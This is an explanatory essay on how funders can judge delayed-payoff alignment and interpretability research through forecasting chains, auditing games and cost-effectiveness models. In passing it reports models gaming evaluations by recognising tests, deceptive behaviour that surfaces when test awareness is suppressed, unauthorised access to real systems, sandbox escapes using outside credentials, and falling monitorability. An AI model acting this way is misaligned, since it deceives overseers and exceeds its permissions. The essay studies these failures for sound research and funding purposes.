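# Choosing progress indicators for alignment and interpretability research whose payoff is delayed

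## Why this research has to be judged by intermediate measures

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, including in situations the developers did not foresee. Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network's internal states lead it to give one answer rather than another. The two overlap because looking inside a system is one way to check whether it behaves well for the right reasons. People in both fields usually justify the work by its effect on systems in use, such as a chatbot deceiving fewer users. That effect is hard to see, so researchers and funders mostly decide what to do next based on intermediate measures, such as a benchmark score, a convincing demonstration, or a developer's decision to adopt a method.

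In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. An agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score on three to five benchmarks for that fault, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark the agents had never seen. The scores are a substitute for how often a model deceives or flatters people in real use, which Chen and colleagues did not measure.

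Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it and found a misbehaviour rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them, a problem known as evaluation awareness. A team under Jack Lindsey then studied the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. They used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in those numbers associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that direction, a technique called steering, and ran the tests again, the misbehaviour rate was roughly 8%.

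### Why the final outcome gives no timely feedback

Neither team could have waited for the effect on the public to find out whether it was on the right track, partly because that effect comes late. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory of keys and values, without recommending any particular action. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers took up the idea and, from 2022, published methods for editing a model's behaviour without retraining it. Getting from one research result to another therefore took about a year, and deployment was still further off. DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to produce benefits within about ten years, so a funder who reviews grants every year or two cannot wait for those benefits before deciding what to support.

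The final outcome also consists largely of harms that do not happen. If a released model causes no trouble, the new method may have removed a fault, the model may never have had one, or the fault may still be there but not have shown itself yet. Telling these apart requires a comparison with a world in which nobody did the research, which nobody can observe. The 0% result for Sonnet 4.5 shows how little an absence of bad behaviour can mean, even under test conditions.

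Nobody can run the direct experiment either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that nobody can safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. It adds that mistakes in physics have tended to surface when other people built on them, whereas an over-optimistic safety assessment could put a misaligned system into use before anyone catches the error. This argument concerns systems far more capable than today's, and it should not be applied to every fault. Deployment does give feedback on faults that are frequent, visible and tolerable. For example, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered its users, a case that Marks (2025) suggests using as test material in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. But deployment gives very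 little feedback on the rare or concealed faults that much of this research is meant to address.

The final outcome of research also depends on whether other people use it, which the research team does not control. Orgad and colleagues describe some of the obstacles to using interpretability methods. Users have to understand a model's internals and know specialised software, and most methods need direct access to the model's weights, which the developers of the most powerful models often do not release. They also cite an analysis by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that interpretability papers do get cited, but that most of the citations do not credit them with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. A sound method that nobody adopts can therefore have less effect than a mediocre one that a developer happened to need. Even with perfect data on harm, the final outcome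 would be a noisy measure of the research's quality.

Finally, the systems that matter most may not exist yet. The DeepMind team describes the ultimate goal of the Sonnet 4.5 work as suppressing evaluation awareness in highly capable future models. Nobody can study those yet, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best substitutes available. But good behaviour in today's limited systems may not carry over to systems with more human-like abilities, which Holden Karnofsky calls the lab mice problem in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He also describes a King Lear problem, named after the king who had to decide how much power to give each daughter before he gave up the throne. An AI system may behave well while people are in control and differently once they are not, and there is no clean way to test for that beforehand.

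### Fields that have a trusted number

Other parts of machine learning have clearer measures of progress than alignment does. Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives three examples. People who design network architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Performance engineers try to raise throughput and cut delay. People who develop reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a model by rewarding it, try to raise the average reward in standard environments. Marks concedes that anyone determined to game these numbers probably could, but in practice this does not seem to matter much. Researchers agree that work which lowers perplexity is probably progress, and they can check whether it does by training a model and measuring its perplexity.

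Alignment research has plenty of numbers too, but there is no agreement that improving them makes anyone safer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that more benchmarks would settle the matter. Only 38% of the benchmarks it covers explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. The typical score is a proxy of a proxy, because the benchmark's builders turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts or scenarios, then reduce the model's responses to a number.

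Marks describes the problems this causes. Nobody can show whether interpretability is more promising than, say, having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, so people argue about it. A project gets roughly one bit of feedback, which is whether the paper is well received after publication. New researchers do not know what to work on. A few senior people set the field's direction, but they have limited time, may be wrong and disagree with each other.

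Expert judgement can be an unreliable substitute for a numerical measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, using human judgements for comparison. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals. One researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of others 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, but only for judgements they held with strong confidence.

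The most common cause of disagreement that the team could identify, at 23%, was that people expected different things to happen, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Feedback from outcomes would settle those questions. But an AI model wrote the proposals, and Baig and colleagues had already filtered them for quality, so many of the differences between proposals may have been small. Where a confident rater scored two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, agreement reached 83%, though on fewer than twenty pairs. Experienced people can probably tell a good proposal from a bad one, but funders mostly have to choose between decent ones, which is harder.

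The AI researcher Richard Ngo does not regard the missing number as a defect. In a reply to Marks, he argued that great science produces new concepts that nobody can score on the old scale. He thinks junior researchers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics". Marks agreed with that last point and said he was defending one measure, the success rate of AI agents that look for hidden faults, rather than metrics in general.

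Ngo's objection is strong against a field that fixes one number early and pushes everyone towards it. It is less help to someone with a budget, who has to continue some projects and stop others, and who will judge them by something, even if it is only reputation. Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he writes that much empirical alignment work looks to him like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, though it is harder than watching a number go up. He worries more about conceptual work, where the main way to check a result is for people to think about it.

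### A running example and its terms

Some of the best available evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault so that they can test methods for finding or fixing it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 of them with 14 different faults, such as excessive deference to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty, all trained not to confess when asked. In an auditing game, an investigator, who can be a person or an AI agent, tries to find the fault without being told what it is. Because the builders know the answer, they can mark the attempt.

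An investigator might use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. They hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as "legal language" or "the user is upset", but the training doesn't guarantee this.

In this invented example, a team of five is building an interpretability tool for auditors, who examine a model for hidden faults before its developer releases it. The tool applies a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the model's activations while the model answers a few hundred ordinary questions, then lists concepts that turn up more often than they should. Auditors use the list to decide what to probe. A funder has promised two years of money but will decide after twelve months whether to continue.

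| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | The effect the research is for: less harm from AI systems in use than there would have been without it | Fewer people come to harm through hidden faults in released models |
| Intermediate outcome | An event or state on the way from a research result to the final outcome | A developer's auditors use the tool before a release |
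| Indicator | Something observable now or soon that people read as evidence of progress towards the final outcome | The share of auditing games that investigators win with the tool |
| Link | One step in the chain from research to final outcome, with a probability that depends on the steps before it | Auditors who use the tool find a fault they would otherwise have missed |
| Lag | The time between a piece of research and a given later outcome | Eighteen months from a working prototype to the first real audit |
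| Surrogate | An intermediate outcome that someone uses to estimate an effect on a later one, valid only under stated assumptions | Faults found before release, as a basis for estimating the harm avoided afterwards |

Indicators are easy to confuse with surrogates. An indicator only has to shift a reasonable person's expectations a little, but a surrogate has to support an estimate of the later effect. That is much harder, and few indicators in this field come close to doing it.

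Any of these measures can also stop tracking its target once people optimise hard for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. In DeepMind's example, a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss real strategic deception.

### Three kinds of success

When people ask whether a project succeeded, they may be asking whether the method worked, whether the field advanced or whether deployed systems became safer. The method worked if it did what its makers wanted in the setting where they tried it. The field advanced if other researchers gained new knowledge or abilities. Deployed systems became safer only if there is less harm than there would have been without the project. Success in one of these senses is weak evidence of success in the others.

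In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the steering method worked at least in part, because it exposed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. Despite years of investment, SAEs did no better there than the much simpler steering vector, which was disappointing but useful for the field to know. Whether the model's users were any safer depends on what Anthropic did after seeing the 8% result.

The evidence from the project by Chen and colleagues is similarly clearer for the method itself than for its wider effects. Their agents' methods reduced the faults, so the method worked. It is less clear whether such agents speed up the field. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one, but the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours each and no chance to revise, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues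 do not treat this as a direct comparison. The study did not examine the effect on deployed systems.

Suppose that after twelve months the hypothetical team's tool finds the planted fault in nine out of ten model organisms. The method has worked on model organisms, but perhaps no other group has learned anything from it, because the result depends on a year of undocumented tuning, and perhaps no developer has tried it. If the team reports this result to its funder as "impact", it has answered the question about the method but not the one about deployed systems.

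## Writing down the chain from a research result to safer deployment

The team in the invented example can connect a good test result with safer deployment by writing down every event that has to happen in between and estimating how likely each one is. Most of the estimates will be guesses, but the list lets the funder see which ones the case for the grant depends on and ask about them.

### Building the chain backwards

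A research team can start by writing down the final outcome, worded so that two people could later agree whether it happened. For example, the team might write that, within three years, its tool will have led a developer to remove at least one hidden fault that would otherwise have harmed users of a released model. Unlike "safer AI", which is too vague, this statement includes a harm, a deadline and a comparison with what would have happened without the tool.

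The team then asks what has to happen just before that. A developer has to learn something from the tool that its other tests missed, and act on it. Before that, the developer's auditors have to use the tool while there is still time to change the model. For this to help, the tool has to work on faults that arise by accident in ordinary training, and the team has little reason to expect that unless it first works on model organisms. People who start at the research end tend to list their own plans, such as a paper, a code release and a workshop, and stop before they reach anyone who could prevent harm.

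A single chain usually leaves out other ways the result could affect deployment. Outside auditors might use the tool even if developers do not, or another group might build something better using its method of ranking concepts. The tool may also cause harm if it finds nothing and the developer, reassured, skips a test that would have caught the fault. The team should write down each of these routes, including the harmful one, as a separate branch.

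Each link then needs a probability, on the assumption that the links before it have held. Rajashree Agrawal and a co-author describe a way to get such numbers out of people in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*. An expert starts with a rough probability for some ultimate event U, say 10%. The expert then picks a related event O and estimates how likely O is, how likely U would be if O happened, and how likely U would be if it did not. Those answers imply a probability for U of their own:

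P(U) = P(O) × P(U if O) + P(not O) × P(U if not O)

In Agrawal's illustration this comes to 13%, so the expert has to revise something. The gap can be much larger for a research project. A team member who gives the tool a 30% chance of working on real faults may have unknowingly assumed that the tests on model organisms would go well.

Finally, the team names something it could observe at each stage, and when.

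| Stage | Indicator | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Researcher-years, money and computing time spent on the problem | Whether the work produces anything, and whether it would have happened without the grant |
| Papers | Publications, citations, downloads of the code | Whether the claims are right, and whether anyone outside research acts on them |
| Test results | Auditing games won with the tool, compared with games won without it | Whether the tool works on faults that nobody planted |
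| Use by developers | A published account of the method's use on a model before release | Whether the method found anything that cheaper tests missed |
| Changed decisions | A delayed release or a retrained model that the developer attributes to the finding | Whether the change prevented harm, and whether the developer would have made it anyway |
| Fewer harms | Incidents per unit of use, counted the same way over time | Which method, if any, caused the fall |

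Inputs and papers are the easiest indicators to count but the weakest evidence about harm. They are more useful for spotting problems than for confirming progress. If the team still has two empty posts at month six, the project is in trouble, but filling them shows only that the team can hire. A missing paper may mean that there is no result, but even a published, well-cited paper may have changed nothing outside the literature, as Mosbach and colleagues found for most citations of interpretability work.

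### What use by a developer looks like

The best public evidence that a developer uses a research method comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. The steering test that exposed hidden misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 is a good example. Anthropic also investigated evaluation awareness for its February 2026 card on Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding that some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, rose modestly when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Anthropic ran the experiment again for Opus 4.7 in April. Repeated use across releases is better evidence than a first appearance, because a developer may try a method once out of curiosity or for publicity.

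SAEs have a similar record. Anthropic trained one on a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, a model it documented in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of that work, lists concepts the SAE identified, including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these were transgressions. The model's actions alone could not have established that awareness, but it is less clear what Anthropic did differently because of the finding.

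A developer can also use a method and still miss serious problems. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for a team to run about a dozen alignment assessments in parallel. According to *Section 4a*, from the same online summary, these did not catch the most concerning behaviours.

Spending on a method is stronger evidence of adoption than a paragraph about it in a document. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model operates tools, looking for misaligned behaviour, and reports a significant computing cost. In the same document, it reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A funder who tracked only how widely monitoring is used would have recorded progress and missed this decline, which makes monitoring less useful.

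Outside assessments can reduce how much a funder has to read. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with solid tests for scheming, but recommends that the company treat prevention as seriously as interpretability and detection. Such an index covers a company's overall practice, so the hypothetical team cannot use it to tell whether its own tool made any difference.

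The recommendation about prevention points to a weak link between finding a fault and preventing the harm it causes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, but the incidents still happened.

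Examples of a research result changing a decision are even harder to find. Suppressing Opus 4.7's sense of being tested raised deceptive behaviour more sharply than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model. The release may have been right, but the finding did not visibly change the decision. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about biological risk in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), asking what higher score would have led Anthropic to declare a threshold crossed. Unless a developer commits to an answer beforehand, outsiders cannot tell whether a different test result would have changed the decision.

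Anthropic's public changes of position do not obviously stem from research methods. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to the incidents. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay a new model to strengthen the company's security first. The delay is a change of decision, but the newspaper's account does not link it to a particular alignment method.

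A developer's own incident reports come closest to a direct measure of harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judges that these cases had minimal real-world impact. It is also publishing such reports more often, so the number of known incidents could rise even as the models improve.

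Test figures can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a model look safer than it is. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, so part of the drop may be due to evaluation awareness, as with Sonnet 4.5.

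The hypothetical team would welcome a mention in a system card, but it would be weak evidence that the tool made deployment safer. The team would learn much more from an account of one fault that the tool found first and what the developer changed as a result. It may have to ask the developer for this privately.

### The running example in numbers

Suppose the team settles on four links.

| Link | Event | Probability |
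|---|---|---|
| L1 | The tool works on model organisms | 0.5 |
| L2 | It works on naturally arising faults | 0.3 if L1 holds, 0.05 if not |
| L3 | A developer uses it in time | 0.4 given L2 |
| L4 | This averts harm | 0.2 given L3 |

The chance that the tool works on natural faults is the sum of the probabilities of the two routes: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175. Multiplying this by 0.4 and 0.2 gives an overall chance of 0.014, or about one in seventy. That may still justify the grant, since a serious harm could cost far more than seventy times as much as the team.

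The same calculation shows how much each result would change the forecast. If the tool works on model organisms, the estimated chance of averting harm rises to 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024. If it fails there, the chance falls to 0.004. Success on natural faults would raise it to 0.08. Success on model organisms can make a good paper, but it would less than double the chance of averting harm. A small pilot on natural faults could change the forecast much more, which is the basic idea behind the value of information.

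These figures leave out the chance that the tool does harm. If the tool does not work on natural faults, which has a probability of 0.825, a developer might still use it, say with probability 0.1. There might then be a 0.05 chance that a clean result leads the developer to drop a test that would have caught a problem. Multiplying these gives a probability of harm of about 0.004. If the harm would be about as large as the benefit, this cancels nearly a third of the expected benefit. The team can reduce this risk by publishing the tool's failures along with its successes.

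### Links that nobody can estimate

The team can test L1 directly and L2 with more effort. It has very little evidence about L3 and L4, but guessing their probabilities would be better than leaving them out, because omitting a link has the same effect as giving it a probability of 1.

A range represents the uncertainty better than a single figure. Suppose L1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, L2 between 0.1 and 0.5 if L1 holds and between 0.02 and 0.1 if not, L3 between 0.1 and 0.7, and L4 between 0.05 and 0.5. The total then runs from about 0.0002 to 0.13, a factor of roughly 600. Those extremes require every guess to be wrong in the same direction, so the plausible range is narrower. L3 and L4 together contribute a factor of 70, and the research links, L1 and L2, contribute a factor of about nine. Another year of tests on model organisms would do almost nothing to reduce the uncertainty in L3 and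 L4.

A funder who only has to rank projects can sometimes ignore the unknown links. For example, a second auditing tool might have a 0.10 chance of working on natural faults, go to the same developers and be used in the same way. The later links would then multiply both tools' chances by the same factor, so the first tool would stay 1.75 times as promising whatever that factor was. The ranking is harder if the second project is a training method with its own path into use. It might also have a 0.10 chance of working, but its later links might come to 0.05 or to 0.3, against 0.08 for the first tool. The training method ranks higher if its later links exceed 0.14, so a funder who cannot tell 0.05 from 0.3 cannot rank the two projects. Sharing later links also doesn't help a funder decide whether either project is a better use of money than something else entirely.

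It can also help to start from the total the funder requires and work out how high L4 must be. Suppose the funder would support the team at any total above 0.005. With 0.175 for the research and 0.4 for use by a developer, L4 only has to exceed about 0.07. People who can't estimate L4 may still agree that it is above 0.07, or find that this is what they disagree about.

Uncertainty about different links often has a common cause, so multiplying their average probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose two links each have a probability of holding that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Each averages 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But if one unknown fact makes both probabilities 0.1 or both 0.9, the chance that both links hold is half of 0.01 plus half of 0.81, which is 0.41. If one probability is 0.9 whenever the other is 0.1, the chance is 0.09.

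Both patterns could occur in the team's chain. A tool with clear, readable output would probably find more natural faults and also be easier to adopt, so L2 and L3 would rise together. But developers may most readily adopt a tool that fits their existing tests, and such a tool may find only what those tests already catch. Conditional probabilities account for either pattern, but only if people consider the other links when they estimate each one. When the two links are both high or both low, seeing the first hold raises the probability of the second from 0.5 to 0.82, so the probability that both hold is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, as before.

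Arguments in words have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case on misalignment as eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is very unlikely. It rests on four narrower claims, based on evidence such as experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment, and each is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately reassuring lines of evidence can justify a strong conclusion, provided they would not all fail for the same reason. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) questions whether a different Anthropic document meets that condition, because the AI evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

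### A real case: quality-adjusted research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, commissioned an explicit model to compare programmes that bring people into AI safety research. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines the model's unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), as a year of work done in the present, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

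Other kinds of work count for more or less than this. A professor is worth 10 scientists, while an engineer or doctoral student is worth 0.1. CAIS also rates research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a planted trigger sets off, as 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The expected output of one participant over 60 years is

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) q(t) dt

where s is the weight for the type of researcher and a is ability. Inside the integral, h is the amount of research done at time t, r its relevance, p productivity, d the discount on later work and q the probability of still being in AI. The modellers calculate this with and without the programme, take the difference and divide by the cost.

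The analysis begins with a toy case in which a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Anyone who does would work on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60 instead of on something irrelevant. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 in total and 58 per million dollars. The real estimates below come from that analysis and a companion one on programmes for professionals.

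| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Five years of funding for one doctoral student, for comparison | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One year of funding for one scientist, for comparison | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
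| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The estimate in the last row is suspect. The modellers assumed that the conference social, which cost about $15 per guest, shifted each guest's later research very slightly towards safety. Added up over many careers, this shift comes to 150 years of research. If the social did not change the guests' research, the true figure is about zero. The modellers do not conclude that CAIS should stop running workshops and prizes, partly because nobody can scale up a social in the same way.

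The tables also show how differences in later links can change a ranking. Before the modellers adjusted for productivity, people leaving the field and the research discount rate, undergraduate stipends scored 18,000 per million dollars and the Trojan Detection Challenge 5,500. The adjustments cut the stipends' score about fiftyfold, because students do most of their research years later, but cut the challenge's score only about fourteenfold. This put the challenge slightly ahead, at 390 to 340. The order of the three professional programmes, which had nearly the same adjustments, did not change.

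A QARY is an input to the chain. It measures how much relevant research is expected to happen, not whether the research succeeds, whether a developer uses it or whether anyone is safer. CAIS deliberately stopped there because estimating the effect on catastrophic risk would have required strong assumptions about how research turns into good outcomes. By contrast, CAIS can at least gather evidence on how many people a programme reaches and what they go on to study. The measure is narrow, though, and excludes work by politicians or lobbyists.

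The modellers call their inputs "first-pass guesses". They took most of them second-hand after brief thought, and did not discuss the Atlas figures with its main organisers. They also warn that two plausible views of which topics are relevant could change the results by a factor of a thousand. One reader asked which inputs reflected CAIS's own opinions and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys. Another looked through the published code and could not find the assumption that the funded scientist has ten times average ability. Nobody could question an unexplained preference for student groups in this way, because it would have no stated inputs to check.

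### Continuing to the final outcome

The later post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates how much existential risk one additional or typical AI safety worker averts, which CAIS would not do. It measures this in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. If returns diminish as the field grows to an ideal size of 100,000 people, who together remove 20 percentage points of risk, an extra career averts 49 microdooms. If risk falls linearly by 10 points as the field grows from 350 to 10,000 people, an extra career averts 10. If the existing 350 people already remove 10 points of risk, and a few of them account for most of that reduction, the mean is 286 microdooms per person and the median is 31.

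These results are easier than QARYs to compare with other uses of a career or a donation, but they contain less information than they seem to. The 286 is the assumed 10 points divided by 350 people. The calculation assumes the effect of the whole field, which is the thing in doubt, and restates it in smaller units. The post calls the models "extremely naive and simple". CAIS's modellers also guessed, but a survey of past participants could correct some of their guesses.

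The same gap appears in more elaborate models. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a software tool to compare causes as different as animal welfare and AI risk. Unlike the microdoom calculations, it allows for projects that backfire. It drew 150,000 random samples by default, but a reader commenting under *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* pointed out that, by the organisation's own account, work on existential risk dominates only after billions of samples. The average depends on outcomes so rare that a default run may contain none.

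The Stanford economist Charles Jones starts instead from what safety is worth. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person. If the danger is spread over twenty years, Jones (2025) reckons that spending 5% of national income a year on prevention could be justified, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". That condition restates L3 and L4. His calculation is a good argument that the final outcome matters, but a funder can learn almost nothing from it about which project would bring that outcome closer.

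### The objection that the numbers are invented

The 0.4 for L3 is made up, but a funder who approves the grant without writing down a number still has to believe that a developer is reasonably likely to use the tool, and nobody can examine that belief. Suppose two reviewers both put the project's total at 0.014. One gives the tool a 0.05 chance of working on natural faults and thinks the rest would be fairly easy, at 0.28. The other gives it a 0.35 chance of working and doubts that developers would do much with it, at 0.04. Over the next six months, the first reviewer should want a pilot on natural faults, and the second should want a conversation with a developer. Agrawal and her co-author recommend having people forecast on each other's chains because of such differences, and because people may also disagree about which steps belong in a chain.

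Writing the numbers down early also makes it harder to reinterpret a result later. If the team agrees in January that success on model organisms would move the total from 0.014 to 0.024, it cannot easily present that success in December as proof of impact.

The totals are misleading if taken literally. A reader of the microdoom post cited Holden Karnofsky's argument that a high estimate from a poor model should shift one's prior view only a little. The reader added that even charities in global health, where feedback is much faster, find such estimates hard to get right. A funder who scores fifty projects and picks the highest total will also tend to pick one whose guesses were too generous, which is a good reason to distrust a score of 29,000.

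The way someone draws the chain can matter as much as the inputs. Five steps at 0.8 each come to 0.33, although the same person might have given the whole stretch 0.7 as a single step. More detail can therefore make a project look worse because people are reluctant to write 0.95. Leaving out routes can also make a project look worse, and this penalises exploratory work most, since nobody can draw the chain for a breakthrough in advance. A difference between 0.014 and 0.011 should not decide which of two teams gets the money. The sixfold gap between 0.004 and 0.024 is a better guide, because the funder can use it to judge how much the first test matters before anyone has run it.

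## Allowing for the delay between research and its effect

The probabilities in the previous section describe how likely each link is to hold, but not when. Timing also matters to a funder who decides after twelve months, because a tool that no developer has used by then may be failing or may be on schedule.

### The parts of the lag

The lag has five parts, each with its own causes. In the invented example, the team might expect the five parts to take three years in total.

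| Part | What has to happen | Months | Complete by month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The tool finds planted faults in model organisms | 8 | 8 |
| Replication | Another group gets the same result | 4 | 12 |
| Engineering | Someone makes the tool fast and reliable enough for auditors | 6 | 18 |
| Adoption | A developer's auditors use it before a release | 8 | 26 |
| Effect | The developer fixes a fault, and users of the released model avoid harm | 10 | 36 |

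This schedule didn't anticipate a developer before month 26, so having none at the twelve-month review is not evidence against the tool. If another group had tried the tool and failed to reproduce the result, that would count against it.

### What studies of medical research found

Medicine has a similar sequence, from laboratory work through trials to routine treatment, and researchers have often tried to measure how long it takes. People usually quote a figure of 17 years. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that put numbers on these lags and found that few measured the same thing. One 17-year estimate covered the time from original research to use in practice. Another came from tracing research on the care of newborns through four generations of cited papers. In a third, 17 years was the longest time from discovering a drug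 to selling it. Morris and colleagues suggest that the estimates may agree partly because citation indexes and people's memories do not reach back far enough to show longer lags.

The length of the delay greatly affects what research is worth. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British research on heart disease earned a 9% annual return in better health, assuming a 17-year lag. The estimated return rises to 13% with a 10-year lag and falls to 6% with a 25-year lag.

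*Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) re-examines the article that most people cite for the figure. That article's own analysis gives 15.6 years from a landmark study to a 50% rate of use. The findings took 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, and most of the delay, another 9.3 years, came between then and their use in practice.

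The measured delay can differ several-fold depending on the starting point. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* covers 22 treatments that German cancer guidelines added between 2022 and 2024. On average, the recommendation came about nine years after the first human trial. For treatments with a phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes last, the recommendation came only 1.7 years after publication of that trial.

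*How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) traced seven treatments and health policies from the point where researchers had defined something to test until it was in use in Britain, which took between 18 and 49 years. Amlodipine, a heart drug, reached phase III trials after six years and national policy 17 years after that. Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression took 15 years to reach human research and 34 more to reach widespread use. Olanzapine, an antipsychotic, took 20 years counting from its discovery, but 28 counting from the early research.

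Hanney and colleagues also had to account for overlapping stages. One study of screening for swollen arteries began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the next trial started in 1989. They counted only the five years before the next trial began, because adding up the full length of every stage would have exaggerated the total delay. The invented team should do the same if a developer tries its prototype before anyone has replicated the result.

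Most of these figures describe research that succeeded. In *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach*, Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) plan to measure how long 159 trial reports took to reach guidelines, but warn that their sample contains only results that a guideline eventually used. Future studies would also have to include results that no guideline has used yet, with statistical methods that count them as "not yet" used instead of dropping them. Otherwise the average leaves out both the slowest results and those that never reach a guideline.

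There is no reason to expect medicine's 17-year delay in alignment research, since a developer can try new software within days and needs no clinical trial. The wide variation in delays and the long wait after publication are more likely to apply to alignment research too.

### Dating two interpretability methods

Activation steering, which Anthropic used to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5, has a fairly clear history. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (May 2022) presented a method of searching for a vector that would make a small language model produce one particular sentence, so each new sentence needed a new search. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, August 2023) replaced the search with a contrast between two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". At the best setting, a vector for weddings raised the share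 of one model's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

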